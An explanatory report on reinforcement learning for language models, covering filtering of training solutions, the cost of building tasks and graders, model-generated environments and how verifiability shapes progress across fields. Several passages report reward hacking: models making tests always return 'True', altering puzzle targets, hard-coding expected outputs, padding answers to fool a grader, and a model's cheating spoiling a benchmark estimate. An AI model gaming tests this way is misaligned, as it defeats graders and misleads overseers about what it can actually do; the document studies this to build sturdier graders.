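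A control run shows that the bad examples were responsible. When the team removed them before fine-tuning Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, cheating stayed near zero through the same reinforcement learning, and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles without cheating. The model trained on the unfiltered set also learned to cheat in a particular way, by making the test always return "True". A smaller Qwen model that learned to cheat from rewards alone changed the puzzle's target number instead.

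The share of bad examples seems to matter more than their number. Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80% after fine-tuning on a set of 2,000 solutions that included 100 cheating ones, but stayed below 20% with about 190 cheating solutions in the larger set. The larger set also involved more fine-tuning, so the comparison isn't exact. This makes hard tasks risky. Because o4-mini cheated when it couldn't find a real solution, a set with harder puzzles would probably contain a larger share of cheating solutions.

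The cheating also spread to other tasks. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's HumanEval programs that passed the visible tests, the share that cheated, for instance by copying in the expected results, rose from 3% to 38%. Another model judged which programs cheated, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

Removing the bad examples was easy here because a program can check the arithmetic exactly. For ordinary software tasks, a developer can at least compare the test files before and after each attempt and discard solutions that changed them. This catches tampering, but not programs that work only on the tested cases.

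### What the filters leave out

These filters all favour tasks with short answers that a program can check. One founder told Barber and Denain that maths tasks are easy to create but don't transfer as well to other abilities. A developer who selects only such tasks can end up with a large set that covers a narrow range of skills.

Token limits narrow the range of problems further. If a policy runs out of tokens on a long problem, the filter records a failure and may drop the problem as too hard. *Learning from Less* suggests that the token limit may matter more than the amount of data for tasks that need long reasoning.

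Keeping only successful solutions has a similar effect on tasks with many steps. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data*, warn that a cleaned-up record of an agent's success often leaves out the failed actions and retries. A model trained on such records gets few examples of recovering from mistakes. They recommend that developers release complete episodes that others can replay.

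Fine-tuning can also teach some tasks that reinforcement learning can't. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees said fine-tuning is more practical when good solutions are easy to produce but a reliable grader is hard to build. A person can choose one good solution by hand, whereas reinforcement learning needs a grader to score every attempt.

### Crediting the data or the method

When a new training recipe produces a better model, it is often unclear which part of the recipe caused the improvement. Li and colleagues point out that reports usually describe the algorithm in detail, but two teams using the same algorithm may have different tasks, verifiers and sources of worked solutions. DAPO changed both the filtering of groups and the loss function, so we can't tell from its overall score how much each change contributed. The primer cites studies in which data often mattered more than the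 algorithm, but those comparisons have the same problem.

A developer can separate the effect of new data from the effect of a new method by training four models, one for each combination of old or new data with the old or new method. Suppose the old data and method score 40, the new data alone 46, the new method alone 43, and both together 52. The separate gains add up to 9 points but the combined gain is 12, so 3 points come from using the two together. This takes four training runs instead of two, plus repeats to measure noise.

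Results also depend on the base model. Li and colleagues describe small sets of worked solutions that produced strong reasoning, but only when the base model already had the skill. They recommend that anyone who publishes a training set with pass rates also report the base model, the verifier, the number of attempts, the sampling settings and the date. Without these details, another team can't tell whether a task labelled medium difficulty will be useful, impossible or already solved for its own model.

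## What tasks and graders cost to make

Pretraining text already exists on the web, but someone has to build most reinforcement learning tasks from scratch. Each task needs a prompt, an environment for the model to act in and a grader that scores the attempt. The cost depends largely on how much skilled human work it takes to write and check these parts, and language models now do some of that work.

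### One task from idea to retirement

Barber and Denain describe a copy of a Bloomberg terminal, a program that shows financial data, in which a model has to find the five-year growth rates of several companies. An invented version of such a task might go through these steps:

1. A finance expert writes the prompt and works out the reference answers. One company's revenue was $100 million in 2020, $130 million in 2021 and $161 million in 2025, so it grew by (161/100)^(1/5) − 1, or 10.0% a year.
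2. Engineers build the copy of the terminal and a grader that compares the model's figures with the expert's.
3. A second expert attempts the task blind, without seeing the reference answers. This person takes "five-year" to mean the last five annual reports, starts from 2021 and gets 5.5%. The prompt is ambiguous, so the first expert adds the dates.
4. Models attack the grader. It accepts any response that contains "10.0%", so one model passes by listing every percentage from 0.0% to 30.0%. The engineers make the grader read one figure per company from a fixed cell, and the attacks start again.
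5. The lab runs the policy on the task many times to check that it sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails.
6. The lab trains on the task and retires it when the policy succeeds too often to learn much more from it.

Models can do most of the work in steps 4 and 5, although a person may have to decide whether an odd solution is cheating. Steps 1 and 3 need people who know the field. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that labs hire such people through contractor firms, usually for at least three months. The contractors design tasks, write solutions, specify what to reward and sometimes grade the model's attempts.

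Recruiting these experts is easier than checking their work. One founder told Barber and Denain that maintaining quality while scaling up is the "number one bottleneck". A researcher worried that contractors might have a language model do the work for them. A manager without the expert's knowledge can't easily tell whether this has happened, and a blind solve takes another expert about as long as the task itself, so every extra task writer adds work for reviewers with similar skills. Reviewers also miss errors, as when the engineers who repaired SWE-Bench Pro left in some tasks that accepted wrong patches.

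Making a grader robust against reward hacking also takes time. A founder said it takes "many many iterations", because each fix can leave another loophole open or create a new one.

### What labs pay

Barber and Denain's interviewees and other reports give these prices:

| Item | Reported price |
|---|---|
| One task | mostly $200 to $2,000, rarely $20,000 |
| Copy of an ordinary website | about $20,000 |
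| Copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 |
| A lab's contract with one vendor | often six or seven figures per quarter |
| Exclusive use | about four to five times the usual price |

The figure for website copies comes from SemiAnalysis, the research firm that published Kourabi and Patel's article. According to the article, OpenAI has bought hundreds of these copies for about $2 million per hundred. The $300,000 figure comes from a single interviewee.

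A copy of a website or program can support hundreds of tasks. At 200 tasks, a $20,000 copy adds $100 to the cost of each task, and a $300,000 copy adds $1,500. A cheap copy can still be a bad purchase. One lab researcher complained that many vendors use a language model to produce buggy websites that are useless for training. A coding environment often holds only one task, but setting up a repository costs relatively little.

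Experts' pay helps explain the price of a task. The news site ForkLog, citing the data company Labelbox, reports that about 20% of Labelbox's contractors earn over $90 an hour and nearly 10% earn over $120. At $100 an hour, $200 buys two hours of work and $2,000 buys 20, before the vendor pays its engineers or makes a profit. The SWE-Bench Pro engineers needed two hours just to review and repair a flagged task, so a $200 budget leaves very little time to check a task written by a well-paid expert.

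Exclusive contracts are expensive because the vendor could otherwise sell the same tasks to other labs at almost no extra cost. ChinaTalk's *Piggybacking to the Frontier* (2026) reports that exclusivity can raise the price to as much as four or five times the usual level, and that American labs pay this to keep their training methods from competitors. Tasks lose value as models improve, so a vendor without an exclusive contract has a reason to sell each one quickly to as many labs as possible.

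Part of the cost of making tasks is buying raw material, such as the internal records of failed start-ups. Jacobs, in *Slack chats and internal data from failed startups*, describes SimpleClosure, a company that helps these start-ups sell their code, emails and messages. It has arranged nearly 100 sales, for $10,000 to $100,000 per start-up. The records show how people divided up work and settled unclear requests, details that are hard to invent convincingly. They also contain information about identifiable employees, and privacy advocates doubt that removing names protects them enough.

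### Total budgets

Barber and Denain write that The Information, a technology news outlet, reported in September 2025 that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in the following year. At $2,000 per task, $1 billion would buy 500,000 tasks.

Even $1 billion a year on environments would be small next to the cost of computing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least $5.9 billion of computing for training, research and internal work in the first half of 2026. At that rate, the $1 billion would equal about 8% of the computing bill. ForkLog reports that OpenAI planned to spend about $1 billion on experts and environments in 2025 and $8 billion by 2030, but cites no original document for these figures.

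Estimates of market size often mix environments with other kinds of data. ChinaTalk says that American companies sell roughly half a billion dollars' worth of data, including environments, to Chinese labs. EconoTimes' *Reports Link U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training* traces the estimate to Forbes and says it covers everything the six largest Chinese labs buy from American data-labelling firms in a year. Nobody quoted in these reports gives a separate figure for environments.

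### The argument for expensive tasks

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, argue that labs should spend much more on each task because training on it uses so much computing. They work at Mechanize, a company that builds and sells such tasks, so they have an interest in high prices. Their calculation has two steps:

500,000 tokens per attempt × $15 per million tokens × 64 attempts = $480 per training run

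$480 × 5 training runs = $2,400

The $15 was the price xAI charged customers for output from its model Grok 4. The 500,000 tokens were a forecast for the following year. In August 2025 the authors were seeing about 100,000 tokens per attempt on advanced tasks, and they assumed that length would keep growing fivefold a year. At 100,000 tokens, five training runs cost $480, so they already considered it inefficient to spend much less than about $500 on a task.

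Suppose a task costs *d* dollars to make and *c* dollars to train on. A lab with a fixed budget pays *c* + *d* for each task it uses. If *c* is $2,400, a $100 task costs $2,500 and a $1,000 task costs $3,400, so the expensive task is the better purchase if the model learns at least 36% more from it. If *c* is $240, the totals are $340 and $1,240, and the model has to learn about 3.6 times as much. The argument therefore depends on the cost of computing and on how much more a model learns from a better task, which Erdil and colleagues don't measure.

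One objection is that the calculation overstates average spending per task, perhaps by a factor of ten, because labs also train on many shorter tasks and computing costs them less than they charge customers. Tom's Hardware calculates that in the first half of 2026 Anthropic kept about 85 cents of each dollar of revenue after paying to serve customers. If xAI had the same margin, computing that customers would buy for $2,400 would cost it only about $350.

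Erdil and colleagues use the customer price because a lab could have sold the computing instead of training with it. This is reasonable when customers want more than the lab can supply, as Anthropic says its customers did. The lower figure is better when chips would otherwise sit idle.

A lab may also be unable to spend as much on tasks as it would like. It can order more chips from an existing industry, but vendors struggle to make more tasks without losing quality. Spending on tasks could therefore stay far below spending on computing, even if better tasks were worth the money.

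### The forecast after a year

Erdil and colleagues predicted that within about a year, labs would choose quality over quantity and probably spend a few thousand dollars per task for their leading models. The top of the price range that Barber and Denain reported in early 2026 only just reaches that level. Their interviews took place before the forecast period ended, so they can't show whether the prediction was right.

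Demand did grow. Kantrowitz (2026), in *Most AI Training Is Moving To Reinforcement Learning, Scale AI Says*, quotes a Scale AI manager who said that over half of the company's training work involved reinforcement learning, up from probably less than a quarter six months earlier. Investors also backed the sellers. Palazzolo, in *‘Reinforcement Learning Gym’ Startup, Buoyed by Labs’ Appetite For Training Data*, reports a $750 million valuation for Fleet, which sells copies of popular applications. Dina (2026), in *Bespoke Labs raises $40M to train reliable AI agents*, reports that Bespoke Labs, another seller, raised $40 million in July. None of this confirms the predicted price per task, because sales can grow through either more tasks or higher prices.

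The forecast that labs would move away from cheap generated tasks looks doubtful. Kourabi and Patel report that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on 24,667 coding tasks extracted from GitHub. At $2,000 each, that many tasks would have cost about $49 million. Kourabi and Patel expect other labs to use automated pipelines as well.

### Running costs

A lab pays again each time the policy attempts a task, for the policy's tokens and for running the environment and grader. ChinaTalk cites a study in which generating attempts took more than 70% of the time spent on reinforcement learning.

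Coding tasks need ordinary processors and memory as well as AI chips. In *daVinci-Env*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow each container 4 processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory when they check a task. Their machines have 128 gigabytes of memory, enough for five containers at full use. Each update in DeepSeek's R1-Zero run used 512 attempts, and running that many containers at once would take 103 such machines. Kourabi and Patel say the infrastructure at labs such as Kimi's can run over 10,000 environments at once.

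A test suite that runs for five minutes adds more than five hours of container time to a group of 64 attempts. Fu and colleagues avoided some of the preparation by reusing the finished container image until its set-up instructions changed. This made each new check about five times as fast when only the test script needed correcting.

Judge models add to the computing that training requires. If a judge reads a 10,000-token response once for each of seven criteria, it reads about 4.5 million tokens over 64 attempts. A policy that writes 500,000 tokens per attempt produces 32 million tokens over the same 64 attempts. Reading usually takes less computing per token than writing, so a judge of similar size would add well under 14% to the computing used to write the attempts. The share rises sharply if the judge reasons at length before each verdict or if the policy's attempts are short.

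Long attempts can leave chips idle. If seven attempts take 10 minutes each and an eighth takes an hour, chips divided equally among them are busy for an average of 27% of that hour. Some labs therefore update the policy's weights while the slow attempts continue. Kourabi and Patel cite a result in which this doubled the number of updates in the same time, although the slow attempts then contain text from more than one version of the policy.

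Physical experiments cost far more than software tests. A single biology experiment can cost hundreds to thousands of dollars and take hours. At $500 each, a group of 64 experiments would cost $32,000.

### Having models build the tasks

If experts are scarce, a lab can have language models build environments instead. The largest public examples start from real software projects, where programmers have already supplied a problem, a fix and tests.

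Fu and colleagues used this approach to build OpenSWE, a collection of Python tasks. They began with about 572,000 proposed code changes on GitHub. DeepSeek-V3.2 read each project's documentation, wrote instructions for setting up a container and wrote a script to run the relevant tests, sometimes adding tests of its own. The pipeline then ran the usual check of the tests against the old code and the original fix. When a check failed, the model read the log and revised its work. It also read the logs of successful checks to catch scripts that reported a pass without running anything. The pipeline produced 45,320 working environments in about two weeks on 64 machines.

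Other systems create faults in working software. SWE-smith edits a program until a test that used to pass fails, so the test can later confirm a repair. CLI-Gym does something similar with command-line environments, according to the survey *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (2026). For tasks with business software, a model can write a small database and the tools that change it. A program then grades a refund, for example, by checking whether the order's record has changed correctly.

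Many generated tasks fail when checked. The table combines figures from Fu and colleagues, Kourabi and Patel, *Envs-FORGE* (2026) and *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL*, a June 2026 overview.

| System | Before checking | Kept | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 450,000 code changes | 21,336 (4.7%) | Tests fail before the fix and pass after it |
| OpenSWE, building | 572,114 code changes | 45,320 (7.9%) | The same, plus a model's review |
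| OpenSWE, selection | 45,320 environments | about 9,000 (20%) | A model solves it in one or two of four attempts |
| Endless Terminals | tasks that could run | about half | A strong model solves it at least once in 16 attempts |
| Four methods compared in *Envs-FORGE* | 194 to 210 tasks | 100 (48% to 52%) | The task passes verification, after repairs if needed |

These percentages can't be compared as measures of quality, because the systems start with different material and apply different conditions. The second OpenSWE filter also removed many usable tasks. A task with a true pass rate of 40% would fail that filter 31% of the time by chance. Some of the environments were faulty, though. In one, the issue required a check on a whole identifier, but the tests accepted a match on its first seven characters.

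### What generated tasks cost

Building OpenSWE's environments cost $891,000, or about $20 for each one built. Fu and colleagues spent another $576,000 on generating attempts and selecting tasks, which brings the cost to about $163 for each of the 9,000 environments they kept. That is close to the $200 low end for commercial tasks, but it also covers about 13,000 worked solutions for fine-tuning.

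Purely synthetic environments can be much cheaper. The methods in *Envs-FORGE* used 2.27 to 2.88 million tokens to produce 100 verified tasks. At the $15 per million tokens that Mechanize assumed, that is less than 50 cents per task. *CrossEnv* (2026) combines environments so one task can use tools and data from several. It generated 51,566 candidate tasks from 100 environments, at about 4,000 tokens per candidate, or 6 cents at the same price. But the 4,000 tokens cover only building the environments, not writing the tasks or discarding the bad ones.

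*CrossEnv* checked 100 of the tasks it kept. Every reference solution ran and earned full marks, and in the cases tested, leaving out a required operation prevented a full score. This confirms that the tasks are solvable and the grader can detect missing steps. It doesn't test whether the instructions are clear to a person attempting the task without seeing the solution, or whether a model trained against the grader could find a way to cheat.

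### What models gain from generated tasks

Fu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on successful attempts by another model, GLM-4.7, without reinforcement learning. The table shows the share of SWE-bench Verified tasks the models then solved, using the same software to act in the environment.

| Source of tasks | 32B model | 72B model |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-rebench | 50.2% | 63.4% |
| OpenSWE | 62.4% | 66.0% |
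| Both | 61.4% | 68.0% |

OpenSWE helped the smaller model much more than SWE-rebench did, but the difference for the larger model was only 2.6 points. OpenSWE also started with more than twice as many environments, so the comparison doesn't show whether better tasks or more tasks made the difference. The 72-billion-weight model also improved from 60.4% to 72.6% on MATH-500, but it was compared with a base model that had received no fine-tuning, so part of the gain could come from learning how to present an answer.

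Some evidence also comes from reinforcement learning. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes AWM, a system that built over 1,000 environments around small databases. Training on them with GRPO improved results on a test of tool use and on tests unlike the training tasks. RLVE is a set of 400 environments that makes problems harder once the policy solves more than 90% of them. Its results improved as the number of environments grew.

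Success on generated tasks doesn't always carry over to tasks that people wrote. *Environment Scaling for Agentic RL* reports that training on Endless Terminals raised scores considerably on that dataset's held-back tasks, but only a little on TerminalBench 2.0, a test written by people. The improvement was larger when the model had first learned from worked examples how to use the terminal software. A direct test of Mechanize's argument would train one model on generated tasks and another on expert-written tasks at the same total cost, but none of these experiments did so.

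Adding more environments also brings smaller gains after a while. In a system called Agent-World, the average score over four areas roughly doubled as the number of environments rose from zero to a few hundred, then levelled off. Choosing what to generate worked better. After each round of training, a model identified the environments where the policy did worst and wrote instructions for new tasks there, and the policy kept improving over successive rounds.

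## Why progress differs between skills

Language models have improved much faster at some skills than at others. One popular explanation is that training works best when a verifier can judge attempts quickly and accurately. But fields where work is easy to check often have other advantages, such as paying customers or a large supply of training text.

### Verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei observes that many tasks are much easier to check than to do. A Sudoku puzzle takes a long time to solve but only moments to check. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli, but it would take years to find out whether it benefits most people.

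Wei's "verifier's law" holds that the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to do it. He adds that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. He lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

1. Objective truth: everyone agrees on which solutions are good.
2. Fast checking: a verdict takes a few seconds.
3. Checking at scale: a verifier can check many solutions at once.
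4. Low noise: verdicts closely follow the real quality of solutions.
5. Graded quality: it is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem.

Speed and scale are separate conditions because updates happen one after another. DeepSeek's R1-Zero run made 10,400 updates with 512 attempts each. If every verdict had required a five-hour laboratory experiment costing $500, the updates would have taken almost six years, even with all 512 experiments for each update running at the same time. The experiments would have cost about $2.7 billion.

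In November 2025, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, gave a shorter list of what a model needs to practise a task. It must be able to start again, make many attempts efficiently and receive a reward automatically (quoted in Willison, 2025). Wei's list doesn't include starting again, which matters because a model can restart a copy of a website many times but can't restart a negotiation with a real customer.

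As evidence for his law, Wei points out that AI has solved most of the tests proposed for it, and that nearly all popular tests meet the first four conditions. But people who write tests choose tasks that are easy to score, so this evidence shows that AI often solves verifiable tasks, not how well it does on tasks that are hard to verify.

The law is also hard to test because people can make a task more verifiable. Wei's examples are writing an answer key for a maths problem and writing a test suite for a program. If training succeeds after someone builds a verifier, that supports the law, but if it fails, a defender can say the verifier wasn't good enough. To test the law fairly, researchers would have to rate how verifiable each task is before training starts.

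Building the verifier can be a large part of the work. *Veritas* (2026) notes that most tasks collected from real use come without one, and that writing one is slow and expensive. A coding agent could speed this up, but coding agents normally check their work by running tests, and there are no ready-made tests for a verifier.

### When checking is harder than doing

The online post *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* argues that people believe checking a solution is easier than producing one because they think of problems chosen for being easy to check. In its counterexample from computer science, it is trivial to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a word and ends, but no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will stop.

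Commenters replied that the verifier doesn't have to handle every program. If it is unclear whether a program halts, the person checking it can send it back and ask for a clearer one. They also suggested that a solution should come with a proof. One commenter noted that it is easy to multiply two large primes but hard to recognise the result as a product of two primes, unless the answer includes the factors, which make it easy to check. Formal proofs in Lean are similar, because the response contains every step the checker needs.

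The post's author answered that checking is hardest when someone is searching for a solution that will fool the verifier. Such a solution won't look doubtful, so nobody will send it back. A critic responded that a flaw is usually easy to confirm once someone points it out, so a second AI system could look for flaws. A third participant objected that confirming individual flaws doesn't show that none are left.

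In reinforcement learning, the policy can act as this adversary without intending to deceive, as when models learned to earn rewards by writing "python" instead of working out sums. The low-noise condition therefore has to hold both for the outputs the policy writes at the start and for those it will learn to write. Wei's law allows that some tasks are hard to check, so the halting example doesn't refute it, but the exchange shows that "easy to verify" is a demanding condition.

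Whether a task is easier to check than to solve also depends on what the verifier knows. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025), language models checked solutions to several kinds of task. On competition maths, grade-school maths, Sudoku and a type of logic puzzle, their accuracy as verifiers was high compared with their accuracy as solvers, and checking brought larger gains than on the other tasks. Those other tasks required essentially the same knowledge to check as to solve. For example, a model that doesn't know a historical date can't tell whether someone else's answer is right unless it can look the date up in a reference book.

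### Six fields compared

The table applies Wei's conditions to six fields. The times are rough, and the last column is a judgment.

| Field | Usual check | Time per verdict | Condition it meets least well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | Answer key | Under a second | Graded quality |
| Research maths | Answer key if one exists, otherwise specialists or a proof checker | Under a second with a key, days or longer with specialists | Fast checking |
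| Software | Tests | Seconds to minutes | Low noise |
| Office work on a computer | Script that inspects the final files, or a judge model | Seconds to minutes | Low noise |
| Laboratory biology | Experiment | Hours or longer | Fast checking and scale |
| Writing | Readers or a judge model | Minutes for a reader, seconds for a judge | Objective truth |

Competition maths improved quickly once developers began to train models on it with answer keys. R1-Zero's score on AIME 2024, for example, rose about fivefold. Research maths improved later, as shown by scores on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems with definite answers. QbitAI (September 2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reports that the best score was about 5% in July 2025 and that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026.

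The first of those scores is for the original 50 problems and the second is for 43 problems in a corrected set, but the corrections explain little of the rise. Epoch AI's update addressed 42% of all FrontierMath problems. Even if errors had made that share of the original 50 unsolvable, a score of 5% on all 50 would be less than 9% on the solvable ones. However, FrontierMath tests only the part of research that ends in a checkable answer, not whether a model can choose a good question or write a proof that other mathematicians accept.

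Progress in software is easier to follow when measured by task length. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) reported that leading models had a 50% time horizon of about 100 minutes on software and research tasks. In June 2026, METR's usual scoring rule put GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon at 11.3 hours, but the model's cheating made that estimate unreliable.

Models looked much weaker at office work on a computer. OSWorld tests simple tasks in ordinary desktop software. Epoch AI's *where is my ten minute agi* reports that people complete about 73% of OSWorld's tasks, with a median time of about 112 seconds, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%. OSWorld's successor, OSWorld 2.0, launched in June 2026 with a full-completion rate of 20.6%. The two tests contain different tasks, so the lower figure doesn't mean that models got worse.

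Poor verifiers may have slowed progress in computer use. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) reports that two earlier automatic judges had false-positive rates of at least 45% and 22%. A new verifier had a rate close to zero and agreed with people about as often as they agreed with one another. If poor verifiers were the main obstacle, training with better ones should now bring rapid gains. In the same study, an AI agent asked to design a verifier reached 70% of expert quality in 5% of the time, but it struggled to find the design decisions that helped most.

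Laboratory biology has far fewer public scores to compare, since every real test needs an experiment. METR's comparison included no biology benchmark and listed ProtocolQA, a set of questions about laboratory procedures, only as a candidate for future work. Scientific tasks done entirely on a computer are easier to score. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) reports a human review in which its verifier accepted 2% of invalid outputs and rejected 2% of valid ones. Tasks can be hard for existing models even when the verifier is accurate, and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max solved only 22.8% of the 3,000 tasks. Wei's law is about how much training with the verifier would raise that score, which a single evaluation can't show.

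People don't agree on what makes writing good, and checking facts can take longer than writing them down. The best evidence on writing comes from broader studies in which people judge written work.

FrontierMath and OSWorld 2.0 have no common scale, because each test's difficulty was a design choice. A score of 97.6% on one and 20.6% on the other therefore can't show which skill is more advanced.

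### Time horizons across fields

METR used human working time as that scale. It took nine existing benchmarks and estimated the 50% time horizon of leading models on each. Leaving out an adjustment for guessing, its formula for the chance of success is

1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(*h*/*t*)))

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon, and β sets how much harder a task gets each time its length doubles. On METR's software tasks, β averages 0.6. At that value, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on 65% of half-hour tasks and 14% of eight-hour tasks.

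| Area | 50% time horizon | Time to double |
|---|---|---|
| Science questions, maths contests and software | 50 to over 200 minutes | 2 to 6 months |
| Computer use through a screen or browser | 40 to 100 times shorter | Similar |
| Tesla's self-driving | Measured differently | About 20 months |
| Questions about videos | No meaningful horizon | Not applicable |

These results from July 2025 partly fit the law. Self-driving improved more slowly, and it is hard to practise on real roads, where failures are rare and dangerous. But computer use, despite much shorter horizons, was improving about as fast as software. The 50-fold gap between them is five to six doublings, or roughly two years at four months each, so it looks more like a late start than a permanently slower rate. OSWorld attributes 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, which suggests a problem with seeing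 and acting rather than with checking.

The comparison can't test the law properly because almost all of its data come from benchmarks that are easy to score. METR points out that reinforcement learning can more easily improve performance on such tasks, and that the choice of benchmarks may favour areas with fast progress. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) cautions that software horizons measure success on tasks with checkable specifications, not reliability on long tasks in general. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks.

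Growth rates also depend on how models are allowed to work. *Think Fast* (2026) measured horizons when models had to answer without writing out their reasoning, and found that they doubled every 373 days. METR's figure for models with full access to reasoning and tools was 182 days. *Think Fast* also covered a broader mix of subjects, so the difference isn't due to reasoning alone. Growth appeared to vary between subjects, but the estimates were noisy.

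### Gains without automatic checks

In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) studied work that has no answer key. They took more than 6,000 tasks from a US government list of occupations and gave written examples of them to 41 language models. Workers with relevant experience rated each response from 1 to 9. A score of 7 or more meant a manager would accept the response without edits.

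Models released in the second quarter of 2024 succeeded on about 60% of tasks that take a person an hour and a half. By the third quarter of 2025, the success rate had risen above 70%. The improvement was similar on short and long tasks. Success rates also varied by type of job, from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% for the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair.

These gains count against a strict version of the law, in which only tasks with good automatic checks improve, but they fit a weaker version in which such tasks improve faster. The study doesn't show what caused the gains, which could have come from pretraining, from training on human preferences or rubrics, or from skills learned on checkable tasks. It is also a limited measure of work, because GPT-4 selected tasks on which a language model was likely to save time, and the workers judged responses without having to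 rely on them in a real job. They may have missed errors that would have surfaced later.

The study also shows how much the choice of scale affects comparisons. Making a task ten times as long lowered an average success rate of 60% to about 53%. With METR's slope (β) of 0.6, the same change would lower it to about 17%. Because length mattered so little, even small improvements in success rate meant that the time horizon doubled every 2.7 months. The pooled slope is below the level at which METR considers a time horizon meaningful. With that slope, the gap of 19 percentage points between legal and maintenance work would become a difference in time horizon of a factor of about 1,000.

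### Does training in one field help in another?

Evidence is mixed on whether skills learned from maths and code carry over easily to other areas. If they did, it would matter less that some skills are harder to verify than others, because a model could learn to reason where checking is easy and apply that skill elsewhere.

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025) compared more than 20 open reasoning models that did well in maths. Only some were also better at other tasks. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) found that reinforcement learning on maths improved results on other maths tests, but the gains did not readily transfer to code, science or logic. The largest models, with 14 billion weights, got worse at one kind of logic puzzle.

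*Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping* (2026) reaches a more hopeful conclusion from Qwen models with 3 and 4 billion weights. After reinforcement learning on maths, their scores for general reasoning and simple programming stayed the same or rose slightly. Both studies found large gains only in maths, and they disagree mainly about whether other skills suffer.

Cheng and colleagues found that the same maths training moved a Qwen and a Gemma model in opposite directions on many other tasks. To explain this, they propose a simplified model in which a policy first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. On a new task, the trained policy keeps only the strategies that work on the most similar training problems, with the same preferences among them as before training.

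Suppose a base model tries strategy A on a new question 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%, and only B works. If maths training favours A and B equally, C disappears and the success rate rises to 30/80, or 37.5%. If training favours A and C, B disappears and the success rate falls to zero. The outcome therefore depends on the new task, the base model and the training problems. This account assumes very simple models, so it is only a possible explanation for mixed results.

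Adding 5,000 coding problems to the maths set improved Qwen's coding but did not improve every skill. A developer who wants a model to learn a particular skill may therefore still need tasks that use it and a way to check the answers.

### Rival explanations

Commercial demand alone is a poor predictor of how quickly a skill improves. Competition maths has few customers and improved very fast, while self-driving has a large potential market and improved slowly in METR's comparison. Demand could still help explain why software improved quickly, since companies pay for programming tools and labs then pay for more coding tasks. But the effect of demand is hard to separate from the effect of how easy a skill is to check. Dubach writes in *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook* that fields with verifiable rewards attract more training environments, so part of the effect of spending may come indirectly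 from easy checking.

The amount of relevant text matters even without a verifier, as DeepSeek showed by training a small model on mathematical text. Dubach also cites the jump in chess skill between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as a sign that ability depends on what labs include in training. Chess was just as easy to check before the jump, so verifiability can't explain its timing. But this is an anecdote, and nobody has reported retraining GPT-4 without the extra chess games.

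A low starting pass rate can make a task look impossible to train on. *three years of progress in 500 lines of code* describes a task in which models had to reproduce an experiment in code. Almost every attempt failed a pass/fail check until GPT-5, but the number of requirements met, out of 14, had been rising since GPT-3.5. If a model meets each requirement independently with probability *q*, it meets all 14 with probability *q*¹⁴. This is 0.006% when *q* is 50%, 4% when it is 80% and 49% when it is 95%. Steady improvement can therefore look sudden. For the same reason, a pass/fail reward may be useless for an early model but informative for a later one on the same task.

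Task length explains some differences within software, where longer tasks are usually harder and leave more chances for a mistake. It explains differences between fields less well. OSWorld's tasks took people about two minutes, yet most systems failed at them, while Epoch AI notes that models can quickly find information in texts that would take most people days to read.

The best way to separate these causes would be to train the same base model in several fields, keeping the text, tasks, starting pass rates and computing power as similar as possible and changing only the verifier. Experiments within single fields have come close to this. Adding a second answer checker in maths and removing coding tasks with faulty tests each raised scores by only two or three points. These gains are much smaller than the differences between fields, but they come from short runs with small models. The experiments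 also compared a fairly good verifier with a better one, so they don't show what happens when a field gets its first usable verifier.
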